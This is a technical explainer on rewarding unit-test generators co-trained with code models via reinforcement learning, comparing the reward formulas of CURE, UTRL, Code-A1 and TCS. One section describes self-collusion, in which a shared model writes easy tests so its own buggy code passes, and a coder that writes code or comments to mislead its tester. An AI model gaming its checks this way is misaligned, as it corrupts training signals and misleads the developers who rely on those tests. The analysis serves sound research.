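# Rewarding unit-test generators for catching faulty solutions from a co-trained code model

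## What does it mean to reward a test generator for catching a code model's mistakes?

Unit tests are small automatic checks of whether a piece of code does what it should. Language models can write both the code and the tests, and since 2025 several research groups have trained the two skills against each other. One model, the coder, writes solutions to programming problems. Another, the test generator, writes unit tests for the same problems and is rewarded when they reject the coder's wrong solutions. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well.

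In co-training, the code model and the test generator learn in the same run, and each affects the other's rewards or training data. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, in which a single model fills both roles under different prompts. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduced UTRL, which keeps two separate models and updates them in turns. The models in this literature are small by current standards, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the problems are short ones like those in programming contests.

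### Unit tests, good and bad

Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers, and the coder writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function works on most lists but fails when every number is negative, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number exceeds 0. A correct version would start from `numbers[0]`.

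A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. In Python it can be a single line, such as `assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9`, which runs the function on the list and raises an error unless the result is 9. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires its test generator to write five tests in this form per response. Other systems feed text to a whole program and compare what it prints with the expected output, but the difference in format doesn't matter here. Several tests for the same problem make up a test suite.

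A test is valid if the problem allows its input and its expected output is correct. Whoever (or whatever) writes the test has to supply both parts, so it can go wrong in more than one way:

| Test | Valid? | Correct version | Faulty version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest([-5, -2]) == -2` | yes | passes | fails | catches the bug |
| `largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9` | yes | passes | passes | misses the bug |
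| `largest([3, 9, 4]) == 4` | no | fails | fails | rejects correct code |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == 0` | no | fails | passes | accepts wrong code |

The test that expects 4 is the dangerous one for training. Anyone who ran it only on the faulty version would count the rejection as a catch, although the test would also reject a correct program. Rewarding every rejection would therefore reward invalid tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, explicitly rule this out because a false expected output "could manufacture an apparent kill", where a "kill" means that a test rejects a program. The test that expects 0 causes a different problem by reversing the verdict, so that the buggy program passes and the correct one fails. A forbidden input can have the same effect. `largest([]) == 0` uses an empty list, which the problem excludes; the faulty version passes and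 the correct one crashes.

Most of these systems check for invalid tests during training by running each test on a reference solution, a program the researchers assume is correct.

### Learning from execution

Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run it. To train a coder, the training program samples several solutions to the same problem, runs each on some tests, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better solutions more likely. The model doesn't need to see a worked answer. The same loop can train a test generator. The program samples several test suites for one problem, runs them on a set of solutions, scores each suite, and makes the high-scoring suites more likely.

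"Better" here means better than the other samples in the group. Most of the systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each of the $G$ outputs sampled for a prompt an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes an output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely. Take four test suites that reject 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the coder's faulty solutions, with that share as the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The suite that found half the bugs receives strong reinforcement even though it missed the other half, because its rivals did worse.

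If all four suites had scored the same, whether they caught everything or nothing, every numerator would be zero and the group's rewards would contribute no learning signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates the strength of the update when rewards are either 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ outputs succeed, it is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight outputs, this factor is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success, and 0 when all succeed or all fail.

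Unanimous groups are common. A model with success probability $p$ produces one with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is about 66% for eight attempts at a 5% success rate. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The paper also reports that the number of prompts with all answers correct kept growing during training. A model's progress therefore reduces its training signal, which matters a good deal when the prompt asks the model to find faults in code from a coder that keeps improving.

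### Why train a test generator at all?

Training problems usually come with tests, called the dataset tests, which decide whether a solution counts as correct. There are often too few of them. Wang and colleagues, motivating Code-A1, note that even carefully curated benchmarks typically offer three to five tests per question, too few to separate a correct program from one that handles only the common inputs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept 6,318 of the 25,433 contest problems in the TACO dataset, about a quarter, after requiring adequate test coverage and at least one Python solution that passed every test. Writing more tests by hand is slow because each needs a correct expected output, and a good test also needs an input that a nearly correct program gets wrong.

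Generated tests can supply the missing reward for coders. Lee and colleagues trained a coder on tests from its co-trained partner, and it then solved 15.3% of problems at the first attempt. The same model solved 15.9% when trained on the dataset tests and less than 12% when trained on tests written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose commercial model. The quality of the tests therefore matters, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write them produced better ones than a much more general system. *ATGen* (2025) reports a similar result for a coder that had no part in training the test generator. Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter coder with the trained generator's tests made it substantially stronger than rewarding it with tests from either of two baseline generators.

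The other main use is best-of-N selection, which happens after training. The coder samples N solutions to a problem and the test generator writes a batch of tests. Every solution is run on every test, and the one that passes the most is selected. This method is attractive because it doesn't need a reference solution, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

An invalid test that favours a bug can cancel a valid test that catches it. Without the test that expects 4, the correct and faulty versions of `largest` each pass two of the three remaining tests in the table for this reason. Adding back the test that expects 4 changes nothing, since both versions fail it. In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of tests grows, a correct solution almost surely outscores a wrong one if and only if tests that are valid and reject the wrong solution are more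 frequent than tests that are invalid and accept it.

The proof treats tests as independent draws, which is optimistic because a model that misreads a problem may well repeat the same wrong expectation across tests. Xu and colleagues derive a related guarantee for their system, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), in which the chance of picking a wrong solution falls exponentially with the number of tests. The guarantee is weak for their TACO runs, which used 16 candidates and 16 pooled tests. Applying their formula to these numbers gives an informative bound only if the rate of valid tests that reject a given wrong candidate exceeds the rate of wrong expected outputs by about 0.58.

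The measured gains are better evidence than the theorems. When the 7-billion-parameter TCS model's own tests were used to select among its solutions, its accuracy on TACO rose from 24.1% to 35.4%. Lee and colleagues used tests from their generators to choose among 32 solutions from a separate 8-billion-parameter coder, whose single attempts were right about 8% of the time. Tests from the untrained generator raised that to 9.8%, tests from the trained one to 14.9%, and the dataset's tests to about 20%. Training therefore closed perhaps half of the gap between the untrained generator's tests and the dataset's.

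### The coder's mistakes as training material

Rewarding a test generator for catching bugs requires a supply of buggy programs. These can come from a fixed collection, such as the wrong solutions in the dataset that Liang and colleagues use, or from correct programs with bugs added on purpose. Co-training uses the faulty programs that the code model already produces.

The coder's faulty solutions take almost no extra compute to obtain. In Code-A1, the coder already samples eight solutions per question for its own training, so the failures among them can be reused and the only added work is running the tests. Their errors are also plausible because they come from attempts to solve the problem by a model that nearly can, whereas a deliberately damaged program may contain an error that no competent programmer would make. Wang and colleagues use this as part of their argument for CURE, saying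 that the coder's incorrect solutions reveal "typical failure modes" from which the test generator can learn to tell good code from bad.

The supply of faulty solutions also stays current, because each training step draws new solutions from the current coder. The test generator therefore trains mostly on errors the coder still makes. Xu and colleagues base their case for TCS on this point. They argue that which tests are informative depends on the solver's current failures, and that a collection of wrong programs assembled before training cannot reflect those failures as they change. This argument would be hard to fault if the test generator were only ever used to check this same coder.

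### Validity, detection on the partner, detection in general

A test's validity depends only on the test and the problem statement, so a generator can become very good at writing valid tests while finding no bugs. For example, a test that asks for the largest number in `[1, 2]` is easy to get right but catches almost nothing. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) reports a tradeoff between correct expected outputs and exposing bugs in models without special training. Tests generated without a prompt to break the faulty code tended to have correct expected outputs but seldom broke it. When prompted to break the code, the models chose more revealing inputs but got the expected outputs wrong more often.

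Liang and colleagues found the same tendency during training. They rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for well-formed, correct tests but not for catching bugs. The share of fully correct tests rose from 28.6% to 47.0%, but the model moved towards easier inputs. The share of faulty programs that its inputs could have exposed, given correct expected outputs, fell from 24.1% to 21.6%. The share it actually caught still rose, from 12.2% to 14.4%, because a test needs a correct expected output to catch a fault and more of the tests now had one.

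Co-training rewards a test generator for catching bugs in its partner coder's solutions. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty solutions in a stated pool that valid generated tests reject, and in co-training the pool comes from one coder at one stage of its training. No such pool exists for bugs in general, because nobody can list every way to get a program wrong. Liang and colleagues say that their own score covers a finite bank of programs and does not measure all possible defects.

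Software engineers have long used a stand-in called the mutation score. A tool takes a correct program, makes copies with one small change each, and reports the share of altered copies that a test suite detects. This score can differ widely from the detection rate against a particular coder. Suppose the tool makes three altered copies of the correct version of `largest`. The first starts `best` at 0, the second turns `>` into `<`, and the third returns the last number instead of `best`. The valid test on `[-5, -2]` detects the first two changes but misses the third, because −2 is both the largest number and the last. The valid test on `[3, 9, 4]` misses the first change and detects the other two. Each test has a mutation score of two thirds. But against a coder whose only habitual error is to start `best` at 0, the test on `[-5, -2]` has a detection rate of 100% and the test on `[3, 9, 4]`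 has a detection rate of zero. Mechanical edits need not resemble the errors that people or models make, but mutation scores don't depend on which coder was in the training run.

The detection reward depends on which code model the tests are run against. When Lee and colleagues replaced the code model in UTRL with an updated one, the reward dropped from 0.626 to 0.375, although the test generator was the same. A developer who wants tests for a colleague's code, or for the output of next year's model, needs a generator that finds bugs in general, but the training reward measures how well the tests catch one particular code model's current mistakes.

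## How do the published systems turn a rejected solution into a reward?

To reward a test for rejecting a program, a system needs evidence that the test is valid, evidence that the program is faulty, and a rule for adding up results over several programs. CURE, UTRL, Code-A1 and TCS each handle these requirements differently. In the table, a *candidate* is a single solution written by the coder.

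| System | Models | The test prompt contains | Each test runs on | Validity check | The coder's reward comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | one, shared | the problem | every solution in the batch | the batch's own correct solutions | dataset tests |
| UTRL | two, in turns | the problem | every solution in the batch | reference solution | generated tests |
| Code-A1 | two, together | the problem and one candidate | that candidate | reference solution | generated tests |
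| TCS | one, shared | the problem and one candidate | that candidate | reference solution | dataset tests |

The coder's faulty solutions against which a system scores its tests make up its *bug pool*.

### CURE: scoring each test against a batch

For each training problem, CURE's shared model samples 16 solutions and, under a second prompt, 16 tests. The second prompt contains no code, so the model has to guess what errors a wrong solution might contain. The model is asked for a test that can distinguish correct code from incorrect code, and advised to start from an input it can "reliably handle" and change the input if the output is uncertain. This advice favours easy inputs, so any incentive to try harder ones has to come from the reward.

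The training software runs every solution on every generated test and on the dataset tests. The results form an execution matrix $B$, where $B_{lk}$ is 1 if solution $l$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. A solution that passes all the dataset tests counts as correct, and any other counts as faulty. Each solution's reward is the number of dataset tests it passes, so the generated tests don't affect the coder's reward. CURE needs no reference solutions, and the CURE paper presents this as a main advantage. But *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a system without reference code can still have reference supervision, and CURE gets its supervision from the dataset tests.

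Wang and colleagues derive CURE's test reward from best-of-N selection. On a randomly chosen generated test, a correct solution gains a point on a faulty one if the test is valid and rejects the faulty one, and loses a point if the test is invalid and accepts it. The expected gain per test is

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

where

- $p_u$ is the probability that a generated test is valid,
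- $p_{01}$ is the probability that a faulty solution passes a valid test,
- $p_{00}$ is the probability that a faulty solution passes an invalid test.

The first subscript digit stands for the solution and the second for the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for right. The derivation assumes that correct solutions pass every valid test and fail every invalid one. If 70% of tests are valid, and faulty solutions pass 40% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones, then $\mu = 0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.39$. If all the tests are valid but every faulty solution passes them, $\mu = 0$.

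The condition in CURE's theorem on best-of-N selection is thus $\mu > 0$. When it holds, the correct solution outscores the faulty one over $m$ independent tests with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. This bound is loose. At $\mu = 0.39$, it guarantees a probability of only 26% with 16 tests and requires 158 tests to reach 95%. The standard form of the same inequality, which Xu and colleagues use in their proof for TCS, has a 2 in place of the 8 and reaches 95% with 40 tests. The theorem is more useful for showing what to optimise, since $\mu$ rises when tests are valid more often and when they catch more faults.

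To reward a single test, Wang and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from that test's column of the matrix. They estimate $p_u$ as 1 if every correct solution in the batch passes the test and as 0 otherwise. The other two probabilities come from the share of faulty solutions that pass. Multiplying by the number of faulty solutions, which is the same for all tests on a problem, gives a simple rule:

$$R_k = \begin{cases} \text{number of faulty solutions that fail test } k & \text{if every correct solution passes it} \\ -(\text{number of faulty solutions that pass test } k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

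Take five solutions to the problem of finding the largest number in a list. A and B are correct, C and D start `best` at 0, and E returns the last number in the list. The matrix for three of the tests from the previous section is:

| Solution | `[-5, -2]`, expects −2 | `[3, 9, 4]`, expects 9 | `[3, 9, 4]`, expects 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (starts at 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
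| D (starts at 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E (returns the last number) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **+2** | **+1** | **−1** |

The test on negative numbers earns the most because two solutions share the bug it catches. The test that expects 4 also rejects C and D, but it rejects A and B too, so its rejections earn nothing, and it loses a point for accepting E. With GRPO's normalisation, the three tests' advantages are about +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34.

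A test that expects 100 on `[3, 9, 4]` would fail all five solutions and score 0, the same as a valid test that catches nothing. Giving both the same score makes sense for best-of-N selection, because neither test changes the ranking of the solutions.

The formula printed in the CURE paper doesn't give these rewards. With $I_l = 1$ for a correct solution and 0 for a faulty one, it reads

$$R_k = -\sum_{l=1}^{n}(1-I_l)B_{lk} + \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{n} I_l B_{lk}\Big)\sum_{l=1}^{n}(1-I_l)$$

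The product runs over all $n$ solutions, so a single faulty solution makes it zero. The score is then minus the number of faulty solutions that pass, so the printed rule in effect rewards every rejection. The three tests above would score −1, −2 and −1, with advantages of about +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. Training would encourage the test that expects 4 and discourage the valid test on the same list, while the test that expects 100 would get the highest possible score.

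The printed product is most likely a notation error. It also appears in the derivation in the paper's appendix, but the verbal explanation of the reward matches a product over the correct solutions only. On the LiveBench benchmark, the share of correct tests from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, which would be strange if training had encouraged nonsensical expected outputs.

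Restricting the product to correct solutions fails when the batch contains none, because a product with no factors equals 1 and every test then counts as valid. Without A and B, the three tests above would score 2, 1 and 2, and the test that expects 100 would score 3. Setting the validity estimate to 0 doesn't help, since the reward again becomes minus the number of faulty solutions that pass, and the test that expects 100 still scores highest. The safe choice is to skip the test update for a coding problem with no correct solutions in the batch.

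All 16 solutions are more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 3% chance of getting all 16 wrong, but at a 2% success rate the chance is 72%. An implementation that mishandles this case would therefore do the most damage on hard problems. If all 16 solutions are correct, every test scores 0 and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

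Wang and colleagues also compared the full reward with a simpler one that gives 1 to any test that all correct solutions pass. After 100 training steps with the 14-billion-parameter model, faulty solutions passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones under the simple reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward. If 70% of tests were valid in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.36 with the simple reward and 0.42 with the full one. Counting the rejected solutions therefore helped, though not by much.

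The 4-billion-parameter CURE model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, trains on a modified reward meant to shorten that reasoning. A test that beats the average for its problem gets a score based only on response length, and shorter responses score higher. All other tests get the same negative score. The number of rejected solutions therefore affects only whether a test beats the average.

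### UTRL: scoring a whole suite

UTRL's test generator also works from the problem statement alone, but each response is a suite of several tests, with some reasoning before each one. The coder samples a batch of solutions at high temperature, a setting that makes the samples more varied. The training software runs the suite on the reference solution and discards any test that the reference solution fails. It then counts how many of the coder's solutions fail at least one remaining test:

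$$R_{\text{disc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\prod_{t \in V} \text{Pass}(i,t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions in the batch, $V$ is the set of valid tests in the suite, and $\text{Pass}(i,t)$ is 1 if solution $i$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. The product is 1 only for a solution that passes every valid test, so the sum counts the solutions that the suite fails to catch. Subtracting their share from 1 leaves the share that fail at least one valid test.

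The formula above corrects another apparent slip. Lee and colleagues print $1-\text{Pass}$ inside the product, which would count a solution as detected if it *passed* at least one valid test. They describe the opposite in their text, and in their illustration a suite earns 0.667 because four of six solutions fail some valid test. For the matrix above, a suite with all three tests should earn 3/5 = 0.6, because its two valid tests together reject C, D and E. The printed formula would give 1.0, counting both correct solutions as detected.

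UTRL scores the suite as a whole, so it rewards the generator for finding different bugs, at least within one suite. On its own, the test on `[-5, -2]` earns 0.4 and the test that expects 9 earns 0.2. Together they earn 0.6. A second test on negative numbers that catches only C and D again would add nothing. CURE scores every test separately, so 16 tests that all catch the most common bug would each earn full credit.

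The denominator contains all the solutions, including the correct ones, which a valid test can't reject. The reward is therefore the detection rate multiplied by the share of solutions that are faulty. In the example, the suite detects every faulty solution but gets a reward of only 0.6, because two of the five solutions are correct.

A coder that is right more often lowers the reward even if its remaining bugs are no harder to find, but this can explain less than half of the drop from 0.626 to 0.375 that followed the coder's update. UTRL's trained coder solved only 15.3% of the evaluation problems at the first attempt, so about 85% of its solutions were faulty. Even if every solution had been faulty before the update, the smaller share of faulty solutions would only have lowered the reward to about 0.53. The rest of the drop has to come from bugs that the tests missed.

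UTRL adds a second reward for validity:

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\text{number of valid tests in the suite}}{\max(|\mathcal{T}|, \tau)}$$

$|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tests in the suite, and $\tau$ is the minimum number the researchers want. A suite with one trivial valid test would score 1 without $\tau$, but it scores 0.1 when $\tau = 10$. As a side effect, invalid tests don't lower the score until the suite has more than $\tau$ tests. For example, seven valid tests score 0.7 with or without three invalid ones added.

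The total reward is $\lambda R_{\text{disc}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{valid}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on detection.

In UTRL, the coder's reward is the share of valid generated tests that its solution passes, so both models can be trained on problems that have a reference solution but no dataset tests. CURE needs dataset tests but not a reference solution.

Lee and colleagues started both models from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained them in long alternating phases on 15,249 problems with solutions from the TACO dataset. They first trained the test generator against a fixed coder. The detection reward rose by only about 0.02 before levelling off after about 50 steps. They then trained the coder on the generator's tests. When they returned to training the generator, its reward started at a new low of 0.375 and rose to 0.447. A third round brought no notable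 improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger test generator could keep improving for more rounds, but they didn't test this.

### Code-A1: scoring a suite against the program in the prompt

Code-A1 trains its coder and test generator in the same steps, and the test generator's prompt includes one of the coder's solutions. The coder writes eight solutions per problem, and the test generator writes eight suites of five tests for each solution, which makes 320 tests per problem.

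In Code-A1 (Wang et al.), the training software checks each test on the reference solution. A test is valid if its function call runs without error, doesn't repeat another call in the suite, and has the correct expected output. If only the expected output is wrong, the software replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test, in order to check the coder on a wider range of inputs. It discards tests that fail for other reasons.

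The reward for a suite has two parts. The validity reward $R_{\text{val}}$ is the share of the five tests that were valid as written. The adversarial reward compares the candidate's results on old and new tests:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}} - \text{Pass}_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

$\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ is the candidate's pass rate on the new suite. $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ is its pass rate on tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed, which Code-A1 stores in its Mistake Book. For a problem with no stored tests, the adversarial reward $R_{\text{adv}}$ is $1 - \text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$. The total reward is $\alpha R_{\text{val}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{adv}}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments.

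Because $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ also covers the repaired tests, an input that makes the program fail earns adversarial credit even if the test generator predicted the wrong output for it. The generator loses only validity credit for the wrong prediction. In UTRL and TCS, such a test earns no credit for exposing the faulty program.

Suppose a candidate passes 60% of the stored tests for its problem. Here are the rewards for three possible suites, next to what they would earn if the problem had no stored tests:

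| Suite | Valid as written | Candidate passes | $R_{\text{val}}$ | $R_{\text{adv}}$ | Total | Total with no stored tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hard inputs, wrong expected outputs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The mixed suite wins in both cases, but with stored tests its lead over the easy suite shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05 because of the division by two. Wang and colleagues intend $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ as a benchmark that shows whether the new tests are harder than the old ones. But all eight suites for one candidate share the same $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$. If GRPO compares those eight suites with each other, as the sampling scheme implies, subtracting the group's mean removes $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$. The stored tests then affect the test generator's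 update only by halving the weight of $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$, which shifts the balance towards validity.

Code-A1 doesn't require candidates to be faulty or label them as such, but its update rule will tend to pick faulty ones. Each problem has eight groups of test suites, and each group contains the eight suites for one candidate. Code-A1 updates the test generator using only the group with the largest variance in reward. A correct candidate passes every valid or repaired test, so its suites can differ only in validity. Suites for a faulty candidate can also differ in how often the program fails.

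The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and on the new suites. If there are no stored tests, the reward is the pass rate on the new suites. Like UTRL's coder, this coder learns from generated tests.

### TCS: valid tests first, counterexamples later

TCS also puts a candidate solution in the test prompt, but a single model writes both the solutions and the tests. Each response contains one test and receives a reward of 0 or 1.

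In Stage 1, a test earns 1 if the reference solution produces the test's expected output and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem statement. The candidate solution doesn't affect this reward. Xu and colleagues include it in the prompt so that the model gets used to the Stage 2 format.

In Stage 2, the test must also make the candidate fail:

$$R_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test is not a copy, the reference solution passes it and the candidate fails it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

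The candidates in Stage 2 are recent solutions by the same model that run but fail at least one dataset test. A crash or a timeout on the new test counts as a failure, so a test that causes an infinite loop can earn the reward.

Training moves on from Stage 1 when about 75% of the tests in the training batches earn the Stage 1 reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached this level at step 200 of 450, and the 7-billion-parameter model at step 40 of 200. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold because Stage 1 progress starts to flatten around that level.

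Training has two stages because Stage 2 gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from. When training used the Stage 2 reward from the beginning, rewards stayed close to zero for many steps.

This is a problem because GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples in which no test earns the reward. Suppose 10% of a model's tests are valid, and 10% of the valid ones break the candidate. Only 1% of its tests earn the Stage 2 reward, and 85% of the groups of 16 that TCS samples contain no rewarded test. With the Stage 1 reward, 10% of the same model's tests are rewarded, and only 19% of groups contain none. Once 75% of its tests are valid, if valid tests still break the candidate as often as before, 7.5% earn the Stage 2 reward and the share of groups with no rewarded test falls from 85% to 29%. Valid tests may break the candidate less often by then, since Liang and colleagues saw a model drift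 towards easier inputs when they rewarded it for correctness alone.

### A batch of programs or one named program

CURE and UTRL run each test on a batch of solutions, whereas TCS runs it on the one program in the prompt, so the two approaches reward different tests. The test `largest([-2, -5]) == -2` catches solutions C and D, which return 0, and solution E, which returns −5. CURE would give it +3, compared with +2 for the test on `[-5, -2]`, which misses E.

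Unlike scoring against a batch, TCS doesn't reward a test more for catching more faulty solutions. If the prompt contains solution C, both tests earn 1, because the reward depends only on whether each test works on C. Xu and colleagues intend this. They want a counterexample to one specific error, whether or not it exposes any other program.

The methods also treat rare bugs differently. A CURE generator has no information about which bugs the current batch contains, so it does best by targeting the errors this coder makes most often. If E's bug appears in only one solution out of a hundred, a test that catches only that bug earns little reward on average. In TCS, the same test earns the full reward whenever E's program is in the prompt. Common bugs still dominate training because they appear in more prompts, but the generator can target a rare bug when a prompt contains it.

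Code-A1 also scores tests against one program, but it counts how many of the five tests the program fails, which favours repeating one kind of test. If the candidate is solution C, five different lists of negative numbers will all break it, and $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ falls to 0. A suite with five kinds of input, only one of them a list of negative numbers, leaves $\text{Pass}_{\text{new}}$ at 0.8, although it catches the same bug and might catch others in another program. UTRL would count C once for either suite. The ban on repeated calls doesn't prevent this kind of repetition, because the five lists are different.

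The systems also differ in how many program runs they need. CURE needs 256 runs per problem to test 16 solutions on 16 generated tests, plus the runs on the dataset tests. TCS needs at most two runs per generated test, one on the reference solution and one on the candidate. But in best-of-N selection, TCS writes a test for each candidate and runs every candidate on all of the tests, so a test rewarded for breaking one program is then used to help rank 16.

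### Could a shared model go easy on itself?

Showing the code to the test generator helps it find specific bugs, but Code-A1 argues that this is unsafe when one model writes both the code and the tests, because it allows *self-collusion*. The model earns more as a coder when its solution passes the generated tests and more as a tester when the solution fails, so it could give up some reward as a tester to gain more as a coder. For example, if it can read in its own solution that `best` starts at 0, it can test only lists of positive numbers and earn full reward for the code. Hiding the code makes this harder, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to the implementation. Code-A1 avoids this trade-off by using two models with opposed rewards.

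The argument depends on the coding role being rewarded for passing its own tests. In TCS, only the dataset tests determine a solution's reward. An easy test that the candidate passes earns no reward in Stage 2 and doesn't raise the coding reward, so the model gains nothing by writing one. TCS can therefore use a shared model and still include the code in the prompt. CURE also scores solutions on dataset tests, so it has the same protection, even though it hides the code as well.

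Even when generated tests determine the coding reward, collusion doesn't necessarily follow. GRPO compares each test with other tests in its group on the test reward alone. An easy test scores lower than a harder valid one, so the model becomes less likely to write it, however well the solution scored. Collusion can develop only if the coding reward influences how the model writes tests. This would happen directly if the training software added the two rewards together. With separate rewards, any influence would have to come through the shared parameters. The Code-A1 experiments don't show whether collusion develops, because the testing role can't see the code in their self-play baseline.

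Even with separate models, Code-A1's coder could in principle learn to write code or comments that lead the test generator to overlook a bug. The coder's output is part of the test generator's prompt, and the coder gets a higher reward when the resulting tests are easy. The test generator's reward pushes against this, since it falls whenever the test generator misses a bug it could have caught. But the coder's incentive disappears only if its reward doesn't depend on the generated tests, as in TCS and CURE.

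## Who decides that a solution is faulty?

Scoring the coder on dataset tests protects its training from a lenient test generator, but in CURE and TCS those tests also determine which solutions count as faulty, and therefore which catches can earn a reward. Strictly, a solution is faulty if it doesn't meet the problem's specification, but the specification is written in English, which a computer can't run. Every system therefore uses a stand-in, and each stand-in misses some bugs. CURE, TCS and ATGen use existing tests, UTRL and Code-A1 use a reference solution, and *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) checks whether a program crashes or hangs.

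### A bug that passes every dataset test

The Code-A1 paper gives a real example from the problem `threeSum`, which asks for all unique triplets in a list that add up to a target. The coder's solution sorts the list, fixes one number, and looks for the other two with a pair of pointers that start at the ends of the remaining list and move towards each other. After finding a triplet, it moves both pointers one step, when it should skip past repeats of the same values. On `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with target 0, it returns the triplet −2, 1, 1 twice.

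This solution passes all eight of the dataset's tests for the problem. One of them seems to check for repeats, since its list of eleven numbers includes two zeros and two −1s, but the bug only appears when both pointers move onto the same values again. The untrained test generator's eight tests also miss the bug. After training, six of its eight tests expose it, including `threeSum([-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], 0) == [[-2, 1, 1]]`. Wang and colleagues picked this problem to illustrate Code-A1, so although it shows that the trained generator can find bugs the dataset's tests miss, it doesn't show how often this happens.

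Suppose a coder writes 16 solutions to this problem. Six are right, four have the repeats bug, and six have other bugs that at least one dataset test catches. The repeats test above and an ordinary test are both valid. The repeats test rejects the four solutions with the repeats bug and two of the six with other bugs. The ordinary test rejects only three solutions, all from the six with other bugs.

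| System | Solutions treated as faulty | Repeats test earns | Ordinary test earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | the six that fail a dataset test | −4 | +3 |
| TCS, Stage 2 | the six that fail a dataset test | 1 against two of the six | 1 against three of the six |
| UTRL (detection reward, one-test suite) | any that fail a valid test | 6/16 = 0.38 | 3/16 = 0.19 |

The repeats test catches twice as many wrong programs, but only UTRL's rule ranks it first.

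### Labels from existing tests

CURE penalises the test that exposes the repeats bug. The four solutions with this bug pass every dataset test, so Wang and colleagues' rule treats them as correct and the repeats test as invalid. The test then loses a point for each of the four solutions that are labelled faulty but pass it. With accurate labels it would have earned +6, but instead training makes the model less likely to write it.

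One faulty solution mislabelled as correct is enough to make a correct test count as invalid. If one in ten of the solutions that pass the dataset tests has a particular hidden bug, a batch with ten passing solutions has a 65% chance of including at least one with that bug. The opposite error can happen on hard problems, where few solutions pass. If all the passing solutions share the repeats bug, a test that expects the doubled triplet counts as valid and earns a point for every solution labelled faulty that fails it.

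TCS does not penalise the model for finding the bug, but the four solutions never enter the buffer of faulty programs that Stage 2 draws on, so the model never gets the chance to break them. Under Xu and colleagues' method, the repeats test can earn a reward only if a program in the buffer has both the repeats bug and another bug that the dataset tests catch.

ATGen has the same limit, though its method is different. Its faulty programs come from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that stays fixed during training. To replace a program that has become too easy, the training software samples new solutions from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the test generator's latest test but fails the human-written test suite. *ATGen* presents this as a way to break the "fixed-difficulty ceiling" of a static collection of bugs. But the human-written suite also imposes a ceiling, because if the generated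 tests caught every program that the suite catches, no program could meet both conditions.

### Labels from a reference solution

In UTRL, Lee and colleagues count any solution that fails a valid test as detected, even if it would have passed the dataset tests. In Code-A1, a candidate with the repeats bug fails the repeats test, which raises the test generator's adversarial reward. The test also goes into the Mistake Book, and later solutions to `threeSum` are run against that test.

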